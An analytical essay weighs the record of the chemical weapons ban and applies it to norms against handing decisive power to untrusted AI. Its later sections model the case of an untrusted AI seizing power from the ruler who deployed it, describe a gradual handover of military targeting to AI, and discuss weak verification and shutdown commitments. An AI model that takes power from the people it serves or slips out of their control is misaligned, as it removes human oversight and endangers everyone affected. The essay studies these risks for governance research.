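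Other governments did little about Iraq's gas attacks at the time, but within five years of the war's end they were signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Taboo or not taboo* (Price 2013) treats the treaty as their response to Iraq. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives a less flattering explanation, that the major powers no longer had much use for gas once they had nuclear weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because governments find it easier to ban a weapon they do not need, and Iraq had just given them a reason to keep it from everyone else.

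### Price's four indicators

In his 2019 article on Syria, Price judged the chemical weapons taboo by the nature of the violations, how third parties reacted, whether states' actions matched their beliefs, and the treaties and organisations that implement it. He found significant violations but concluded that the overall trend did not point to erosion.

Syria used gas hundreds of times after joining the CWC, but nobody claimed a right to do so. Price noted in Good Authority in April 2017 that everyone accused of using gas in Syria, even Islamic State, had denied it and blamed somebody else. He thinks governments have challenged the norm against torture more vigorously than the one against chemical weapons. Assad's denials are weak evidence of his own beliefs but better evidence of his audience's, because he would have had no need to lie to people who thought gas acceptable.

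The reactions of other governments are harder to judge. The threats and strikes against Assad went far beyond anything Saddam faced in the 1980s, and Price counts Syria's disarmament in 2013 as a success for the norm. But he called the lack of a UN response to the later chlorine attacks "a serious failure to reinforce the taboo" and thought it had encouraged Assad to continue.

Few states seem to have followed Assad's example. Mauroni (2016), in *Syria Hasn't Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes*, noted that the Pentagon listed 25 countries as developing or acquiring chemical weapons in 2001, and that he could count fewer than five by 2016. The comparison may overstate the change, because American intelligence in those years believed Iraq had weapons it did not have. Mauroni also plays down chlorine bombs, which he calls chemical weapons only "in theory". Excluding chlorine makes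 the ban look much stronger, but Assad's forces used mostly chlorine.

The growth in CWC membership supports Price's argument most clearly. Six states remained outside the treaty after Syria joined in 2013, and by 2017 he counted four.

It is less clear what would have counted against Price's verdict. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists setbacks that commentators believed the norm had survived, including the absence of air strikes after Ghouta and the Security Council's failure to agree on a way of assigning blame for the massacre. If both outrage at an attack and the absence of attacks show that a norm is strong, the claim is almost impossible to test. Fair signs of erosion would be a government openly claiming a right to use gas, members leaving the CWC, armies preparing for gas warfare again, or outsiders no longer reacting to attacks. In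 Syria's case, only the last happened, and mainly with the smaller chlorine attacks. Price's verdict therefore seems right for sarin but too generous for chlorine.

### Whom the ban protects

The political scientists Güneş Murat Tezcür and Doreen Horschig argue that the ban has never applied equally to everybody. They examined colonial wars between the world wars and later civil wars in the Middle East, and found that outsiders reacted weakly and inconsistently when they did not consider the victims part of the civilised order. Their argument builds on the philosopher Judith Butler's distinction between lives that others consider worth grieving and lives that others do not.

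Price accepts part of this history, including the weak response to Iraq, but he thinks the CWC and the response to Ghouta broke with the old pattern. Tezcür and Horschig think the pattern continued. They point to credible allegations that Sudan used chemical weapons in Darfur in 2016, which brought no international reaction. By contrast, more than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats in 2018 after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England.

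Tezcür and Horschig also dispute Price and Tannenwald's use of Algeria as evidence for the norm. They suggest that France did not use gas there because it already had complete military superiority and so had no need to, but they acknowledge that a satisfactory answer would take much more research.

The status of the victims cannot fully explain how outsiders reacted. Foreign governments responded to sarin attacks in Syria with threats and missile strikes but did neither after most chlorine attacks, even though both agents killed people in the same provinces. The type of agent and the number of deaths evidently also mattered. So did alliances, since the United States responded mildly to Iraq's chemical attacks because it wanted Iran to lose the war. The argument also becomes circular if researchers infer whose lives outsiders valued from how strongly those outsiders reacted.

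Still, if Tezcür and Horschig are right, outsiders enforce the ban least in the conflicts where a threatened ruler is most tempted to break it. A ruler who fears overthrow is often fighting his own citizens, and sometimes a minority that few foreign governments care about.

### What enforcing the ban may cost

Michelle Bentley (2016), in a book also called *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argues that governments used the taboo to advance their own policies and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. She also criticises the false hierarchies created by treating chemical weapons as a special evil. Assad, for example, could surrender most of his sarin and go on killing far more people with barrel bombs.

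Price had answered similar criticism in 2013. He wrote that conventional weapons had by then killed about 100,000 Syrians without spurring any country to meaningful action, whereas gas attacks had prompted a response. He added that concern about gas had not displaced any other intervention, because no country had been contemplating one. That last claim is too strong, since several governments were already arming the rebels, but he is right that critics need to show what outsiders would otherwise have done. Charli Carpenter, one of the scholars he was answering, replied that she still worried the taboo might implicitly permit conventional atrocities, but she agreed that this was an empirical question. Price concedes that the taboo has helped make other weapons seem normal.

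The disarmament deal gives Bentley some support, because it made Washington depend for months on a government it wanted to replace. But her argument is more about the norm's harmful effects than its strength, and the norm could hardly have distorted American policy if nobody had taken it seriously.

### The case for erosion

The Foreign Policy Research Institute bases its case on Syria and two assassination plots. In 2017 assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader at Kuala Lumpur airport. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 Skripal poisoning, but Russia denied it. The institute argues that chemical weapons look like a lesser threat than nuclear ones, that governments enforce the ban unevenly, and that each breach sets a dangerous precedent.

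These breaches are serious, but they show erosion only if the ban was once stronger. The weak response to Iraq in the 1980s suggests that the ban was not the universal red line the institute assumes it once was. Poison is not a new tool of assassination either. Rhodesia used it in the 1970s, and Chile's military government reportedly used sarin against its opponents in the same decade.

Price's verdict concerns warfare, so he and the institute could both be right if governments have become more willing to poison individuals but no more willing to gas armies and towns. Neither Vladimir Putin nor Kim Jong-un was in visible danger of losing power at the time of the two assassination plots, so the plots do not support the survival explanation.

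### Syria, Ukraine and Sudan

International bodies have become much better at naming offenders. In 2016 a joint team of the OPCW and the UN, the first with a mandate to do so, blamed the Syrian government for at least three attacks and Islamic State for one. After Russia ended that team's mandate, the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2020 its new team blamed Assad's air force for three attacks, and the following April the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any state. The suspension was a mild penalty for killing civilians with nerve gas, but Russia could not veto it.

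Little has been confirmed about the use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. OPCW laboratories found CS, a type of tear gas, in samples from the front in 2024, but the organisation did not say who had used it. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a weapon of war. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. According to the Ukrainian news site bigmir)net (2026), Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, calls Russia a systematic violator of the treaty. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), Russia's envoy to the OPCW told the 2026 conference of the treaty's members that Ukraine had used toxic substances on Russians and that its Western sponsors were covering this up.

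If the accusations that Russia has used gas in Ukraine are true, fear of losing power is unlikely to be the reason. Russia is the invader, and its government has mostly looked secure. A better explanation would be that gas is militarily useful against soldiers in trenches.

Sudan matters more for the survival explanation because its rulers were in real danger. War broke out in April 2023 between the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. By 2024 the army had lost most of the capital, Khartoum, and al-Burhan's government was working from Port Sudan. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) describes an investigation by the French broadcaster France 24 indicating that the army may have used chlorine in two incidents in September 2024.

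The Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* includes an Indian exporter's explanation that the Sudanese importer had promised to use the chlorine only for drinking water. The promise was believable because an estimated 17 million people in Sudan lack safe water. If other governments stopped all such shipments, many of those people would become ill.

The United States had already accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons when it sanctioned al-Burhan in January 2025, but Human Rights Watch notes that the US government published no evidence. The United States has since imposed two more rounds of sanctions. The Standard's *US imposes fresh sanctions on Sudan over alleged chemical weapons use* reports that the second, which took effect on 20 July 2026, tightened export controls and requires the United States to oppose international loans to Sudan. Three days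 later, Sudan's government complained that the United States had ignored its invitation to send experts, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026).

Sudan's own inquiry has moved slowly. In May 2025 al-Burhan said that a national committee would report immediately, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, and an interim report reached the OPCW in July 2026. That November, Sudan told the other members of the CWC that the committee had begun the steps needed to verify the allegations. In the same statement, summarized in AllAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), Sudan welcomed the new Syrian government's cooperation with inspectors.

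The evidence that Sudan's army used chlorine is suggestive, but it comes from journalists and a foreign government rather than from an international investigation. If the attacks happened, al-Burhan's army, like Assad's in 2015, was in serious danger and turned to a chemical it could lawfully import. The attacks would also count against Price's prediction that few would follow Assad's example.

| Case | Established | Disputed or unconfirmed | Danger to the rulers |
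|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2013–2019 | International investigators blame the government for several sarin and chlorine attacks | Many smaller attacks in GPPi's count | High until late 2015, then lower |
| Assassination plots, 2017 and 2018 | VX killed Kim Jong-nam, and a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the Skripals | Whether North Korea and Russia ordered them, which both deny | Low |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | CS at the front | Who used it, and whether anyone used more dangerous agents | Low in Moscow, high in Kyiv early in the war |
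| Sudan, 2024 | No international finding yet | Chlorine attacks by the army | High |

Recent votes at the OPCW are weaker evidence than they may appear. On 24 November 2026, members approved Africa's candidates for the Executive Council, which is now examining the allegations against Sudan. Sudan was not among them, but Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, reports that Rwanda is losing its seat too, and nobody accuses Rwanda of using gas. Ordinary rotation may explain both. Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), it received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia. Many delegates were probably voting against the invasion of Ukraine as much as against any chemical attack.

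### What public aversion can show

Price's third indicator includes what people believe, which surveys can measure directly, at least among citizens. For *The lesser evil*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) had 2,350 Americans and Britons read about a fictional war with North Korea. An American and British coalition had pushed the invaders out of South Korea but was taking heavy losses as it advanced into the North. Its commander proposed forcing a surrender with a conventional bombing campaign, a nuclear strike or a chemical strike, depending on the respondent's randomly assigned group.

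Among the 2,138 people who passed the attention checks, 43% approved of the conventional bombing, 21% of the nuclear strike and 14% of the chemical strike. Respondents expected the nuclear strike to kill more civilians than the chemical strike, so they were not simply choosing the less deadly option. Some also read an estimate of civilian deaths, ranging from 25,000 to 160,000, which did not significantly change their approval. People reacted more to the kind of weapon than to the number of dead, which is what we would expect from a taboo. However, approval of the nuclear and chemical strikes differed by only seven percentage points, much less than either differed from approval of the conventional bombing.

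A follow-up survey of 596 people offers a possible reason for the difference. Most considered chemical and nuclear weapons equally immoral. But more than twice as many associated chemical weapons with "rogue states" as did so for nuclear weapons, and 60% linked nuclear weapons more closely with modern, powerful countries. Some of the aversion to gas may therefore be a wish not to resemble the governments that use it. Tezcür and Horschig describe a similar hierarchy, but theirs ranks the victims of gas instead of its users.

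Whether people support chemical or nuclear strikes less may depend on how researchers ask. *Too Brutal for War*, another survey experiment, found that Americans supported nuclear strikes least, below chemical and biological ones. The estimated number of casualties influenced their answers most.

This evidence cannot show what a threatened ruler would do. Smetana and colleagues' respondents were in no danger, and the scenario ruled out nuclear or chemical retaliation by North Korea. Even so, about one in seven accepted a gas attack. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, which distinguishes sincere from insincere supporters of the norm, cites research suggesting that citizens and elites may break a taboo for military advantage or to save their own soldiers. Smetana and colleagues also report substantial differences between elites and the public in *Elite-public gaps in support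 for nuclear and chemical strikes*, so a survey of citizens is a poor guide even to the views of officials in a democracy.

Saddam and Assad did not have to answer to American or British voters. Public disgust could restrain them only if it led foreign governments to act, and that link is weak. The Ghouta attack in 2013 horrified people in the United States and Britain, but there was little public support in either country for bombing Syria in response.

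### Accountability since Assad's fall

Since December 2024, Syria's new government has helped expose far more of Assad's programme than inspectors could while he was in power. Syria had failed to declare the munitions disclosed in May 2026 for more than twelve years after it joined the CWC. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that in August her teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

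Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, used to lead the White Helmets, the rescue workers who treated many gas victims. Shatta (2026), writing for Syria's state news agency, reports that al-Saleh held up a piece of plastic at the November conference, marked with the code of the first weapon his teams had destroyed. He told delegates that two years earlier the Syrian file had been almost completely deadlocked, until the revolution succeeded.

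His speech is evidence for the norm, because a new government seeking acceptance abroad presented the destruction of chemical weapons as a reason to accept it. It is less reassuring about the treaty, because inspectors had doubted Assad's declarations for years but gained access to what he had hidden only after he was overthrown.

Prosecutors have moved more slowly than the teams destroying the bombs. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the attacks of August 2013. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he was still president when they issued it, and the judges soon signed another. Russia is unlikely to hand him over. The penalty that the simple model assigns to a ruler who uses gas and then loses power has so far been small for Assad.

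Officers who served Assad may face a greater risk of punishment than he does, because most cannot count on refuge in Moscow. The arrests in Syria in 2026 could make officers elsewhere hesitate to carry out an order to use gas, especially if they expect their ruler to fall. But an officer who has already used gas may fight harder to keep the regime in power, since its defeat could send him to prison.

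## What the record suggests about norms against empowering untrusted AI

Governments took more than seventy years to turn the Geneva Protocol into a treaty with inspectors, and Assad, who feared losing power, broke that treaty within months of joining it. A norm against handing power to untrusted AI would start with far less history and enforcement, so it might also fail to restrain a ruler in his position.

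### The argument by analogy

The full argument has four steps:

1. Rulers who faced ruin broke an old ban that governments had written into treaties.
2. A norm against giving decisive power to untrusted AI would be younger and weaker.
3. A government that is losing a war could expect such an AI to improve its chances.
4. A losing government might therefore break the AI norm too.

The argument needs the third step because, in the simple model, even a desperate ruler would not accept a penalty for a weapon that does not help him.

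The argument as a whole is inferred from the history of chemical weapons, and researchers have not tested it. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) raise a similar concern based on how war changes decisions about AI. They cover civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of direct war between great powers. Time pressure and scarce resources may lead combatants to deploy misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those of their operators. A long war can also weaken a state's institutions until AI does the work of officials and officers. Kempkey and her co-authors call this the most speculative part of their paper, and it applies only if such governments obtain highly capable AI.

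Researchers who compare limits on AI with the CWC have been more interested in inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international arrangements, including the OPCW, and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because the convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the OPCW as a model for controlling the computing power that advanced AI needs, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several authors who draw on the CWC in thinking about agreements on military AI.

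Syria shows the limits of this approach, because neither the inspectors nor the later investigations stopped the gas attacks. Inspection can show that a ruler has broken a rule, but someone still has to punish him.

### How well the steps hold up

Saddam and Assad broke the chemical weapons ban while they were in danger, but secure rulers broke it too, and some governments that faced defeat did not. The history therefore supports the claim that a written ban may not stop a threatened ruler, but it gives much less support to the claim that the threat makes him break it.

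A norm against empowering untrusted AI would be younger than the one against chemical weapons, but age is a poor measure of a norm's strength. The Geneva Protocol was over fifty years old when Iraq violated it, while the nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes developed without a treaty banning the weapons' use. A Hoover Institution essay traces the ban on gas from a partial law to a taboo backed by monitoring, beginning with the gas attacks at Ypres in the First World War. No comparable event has happened with AI, so a norm against empowering it might have to form before anybody has seen the harm, which would probably make the norm weaker.

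It is less clear that an untrusted AI would help a losing army. According to Kempkey and colleagues, this depends on how much speed and capability the army would give up by choosing a safer system, and on how much its commanders value reliable and predictable weapons. If a trusted AI is nearly as good, even a desperate government gains little by using an untrusted one. Good trusted systems might make untrusted AI unnecessary, just as the head of Iraq's air force once thought new conventional bombs had made gas unnecessary.

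The conclusion that a losing side might break the norm is true of almost any norm. Knowing what makes a breach likely would be more useful, and that requires looking at the details.

### Likenesses

Iraq began producing gas on an industrial scale, and Syria built up its arsenal, before either regime was close to falling. In a crisis, a ruler mostly has to use what already exists. AI companies are building more capable systems in peacetime, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* notes that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security. If AI resembles gas in this respect, limits on what governments and companies build beforehand may matter more than rules about what they do in an emergency.

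Power can also pass to an AI in small steps that are easy to deny, much as Assad's forces turned to chlorine attacks too small to provoke air strikes. An army might start by letting a system suggest targets. Later its officers might approve the suggestions in batches, and finally stop checking them because too many arrive at once. No step in this hypothetical sequence looks like an obvious breach. The ban on gas covers any use in war, even if outsiders did not enforce it against every use. Nobody has defined how much authority is too much for an AI, so the norm would be closer to Obama's warning about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons than to the CWC.

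Both technologies also have civilian uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that many of the ingredients and factories behind chemical weapons serve ordinary industry, but that the weapons themselves are not dual-use. However, the chlorine that Syrian helicopters dropped needed no conversion. An AI model may need none either, since the same system could plan both supply convoys and offensives, depending on the authority its operators give it. The CWC addresses this by defining a weapon by its purpose. An AI norm would probably have to do the same, although inspectors cannot easily determine what a system is for.

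Finally, outsiders may tolerate a violator who is useful to them. The United States said little about Iraq's use of gas because it did not want Iran to win, and a great power might be just as forgiving of an ally's reckless use of AI, especially if its own companies had supplied the system. However, Iraqi gas did not endanger American cities, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control over a superintelligent AI as a harm to everyone. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop its ally, but it would have to believe it about the particular system the ally was using, during a war it wanted the ally to win.

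### Differences

Private companies hold much of the AI capability, and they could cut off a government that uses AI on their servers. The West German firms that built Iraq's main chemical weapons plant had less leverage, because a finished plant can keep running without its builders. But the ability to cut off access is a weak safeguard, because a government at war can seize data centres on its own territory or force the staff to cooperate. It offers no protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

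An AI can also replace some of the officers and crews who might have refused an order to use gas, although someone still has to give it access.

A breach of a norm against empowering untrusted AI may be much harder to detect than a chemical attack. Gas attacks leave injured people and unexploded bombs behind, but a decision to let an AI run a military campaign leaves no such traces. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies even in peacetime. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

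Invited evaluators face limits too. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that other developers would not see it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A defence ministry at war would presumably show outsiders far less.

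*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that people may soon be able to build dangerous AI in secret, as if they could assemble a nuclear weapon in a basement. That seems exaggerated for the most capable systems, which take enormous computing power to train. But a finished model is a set of files, and a government could hide a copy much more easily than a chemical weapons factory.

A ruler who breaches the norm by giving an untrusted AI decisive power may also be unable to take that power back if he regrets it. Assad, by contrast, could have stopped the gas attacks whenever he liked, and he surrendered most of his stockpile under threat.

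The largest difference is that an untrusted AI, unlike gas, could pursue aims of its own. When Iraqi gas blew back onto Iraqi troops, it endangered them but not Saddam. An untrusted AI could remove the ruler who used it, even after winning the war for him. No foreign government would have to impose this penalty, so it would not depend on allies, vetoes or proof of who was responsible.

### A ruler who may lose power to his own AI

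A small change to the simple model for gas covers this danger. Let s0 again be the ruler's chance of keeping power without the weapon, and let s1 be his chance with an AI that stays loyal. Suppose the AI takes power from him with probability q, whatever happens in the war. Staying in power is worth V to him, an ordinary defeat is worth nothing, and losing power to the AI is worse than defeat by D.

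If foreign governments impose no penalty, he can expect s0 × V without the AI and (1 − q) × s1 × V − q × D with it. Using the AI pays when

q < (s1 − s0) / (s1 + D/V)

The table shows the highest chance of a takeover that each ruler would accept. The first two columns of figures use the odds from the gas example, and the last is for an AI that changes the odds far more. All the numbers are illustrative.

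| How the ruler rates a takeover by the AI | Chance rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | Chance rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | Chance rises from 0.05 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than defeat (D = 0) | 5.3% | 50% | 90% |
| Twice as bad as defeat (D = V) | 2.6% | 4.5% | 30% |
| Eleven times as bad (D = 10V) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

If the ruler thinks an AI takeover is no worse than defeat, he risks only what he is about to lose anyway, and he will accept terrible odds. If he thinks it is much worse, desperation by itself makes almost no difference, so the secure and threatened rulers in the first two columns have nearly the same limit. The limit then depends on how much the AI improves his chances of survival, and a losing ruler has more room to gain. A ruler with a 90% chance can add ten percentage points at most, while one with a 5% chance could add ninety-five.

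Roussel and colleagues assume that a state racing toward superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A 15% chance of takeover would deter the secure ruler in every row. It would deter the threatened ruler who expects a small gain, unless he thinks a takeover is no worse than defeat. The threatened ruler who expects a large gain would hold back only in the bottom row.

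Much therefore depends on how bad the ruler thinks an AI takeover would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, which would put them in one of the lower rows. But rulers make these decisions, and their interests differ from those of their states. A ruler who expects to die as Gaddafi and Saddam did has little more to lose if an AI removes him, unless he cares what happens to his family or his country afterwards. An assurance that he would survive defeat, such as an offer of exile, would make the AI less attractive because defeat would then be much better for him than a takeover.

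*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a similar quantity in an older model of an AI race. Armstrong and colleagues used "enmity" to mean how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. War presumably raises enmity, since each side tells its people that defeat would be a catastrophe.

The table assumes that the AI might seize power even if the ruler loses the war. If it could do so only after victory, a ruler close to defeat would probably never face that danger. In the bottom row, the threatened ruler whose chance rises from 0.05 to 0.10 would then accept a takeover risk of up to 4.5% after victory, instead of 0.5%, while the secure ruler's limit would hardly change. The risk of a takeover that can come only after victory is therefore less of a deterrent to desperate rulers, for the same reason that slow sanctions are.

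A ruler deciding whether to empower an untrusted AI must also consider what his enemy will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of catastrophe does not deter competitors in an AI race, because the disaster would hit them all equally and so cancels out when each decides whether to wait. Roussel and colleagues find instead that pausing can serve each state's own interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether holding back makes a state any safer. If his enemy will empower an untrusted AI anyway, the ruler already faces most of the danger, and only the risk he would add should affect his decision.

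Roussel and colleagues also describe an uneven case they call Subversion, where the leading state pauses and the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The case concerns superpowers competing to build superintelligence, not a regime losing a war, but the trailing state's reasoning resembles that of a leader gambling for resurrection.

The risk of an AI takeover deters a ruler only as far as he believes in it. Nobody can verify that an untrusted AI will stay loyal, so he has to guess, and officials who are afraid to bring bad news may assure him that it will. No ruler has yet lost a country to an AI, so he also has no example to frighten him. Even a penalty as severe as losing power to the AI could fail to deter a ruler who underestimates the risk.

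### What governments and companies have promised

As of early December 2026, the relevant commitments are mostly declarations and proposals. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published in the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), names loss of control as a risk. Developers promise to install mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also see value in sharing information about serious loss-of-control incidents.

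Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch list has nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the company Sakana AI. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* that the Call remains open to new signatories, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company. Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Sudan appear on neither list.

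Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados where participants urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The part of his appeal that bears most directly on war was his call for action against weapons that make autonomous decisions, reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

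On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

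Anthropic's chief science officer answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to offset. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has learned to predict text. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

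### Whether any of this would bind a government at war

None of these commitments would bind a government at war as firmly as the CWC bound Assad. The Paris Call does not mention armed forces or war. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards it relies on and also oversee compliance, so a government at war would in effect supervise itself. The companies' promise to shut down models "within their control" would not cover a copy that an army had taken over. Guterres's framework does not exist yet, and the states with the most to gain from military AI may refuse to join or insist on national security exceptions.

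Domestic law has similar limits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Such a law would bind the companies more tightly than a declaration does, but Congress could also suspend it, and might do so quickly if the country were frightened.

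The history of nuclear arms control suggests that verification would be among the first commitments a threatened government abandoned. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine. It suspended its participation the following February, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but each had fewer ways to check the other's compliance. Russia was not facing defeat at home, and a government that was would have even more reason to keep foreigners away from its most important military systems.

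OpenAI's proposal might matter more in a war than the Paris Call, even though it is addressed to companies. A working limit on capability would mean that less capable AI was available when a war began, much as disarmament reduced the sarin available to Assad. But a government could take a model that met the perplexity limit and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at military tasks without changing its score. Assad got around the CWC similarly by turning to chlorine.
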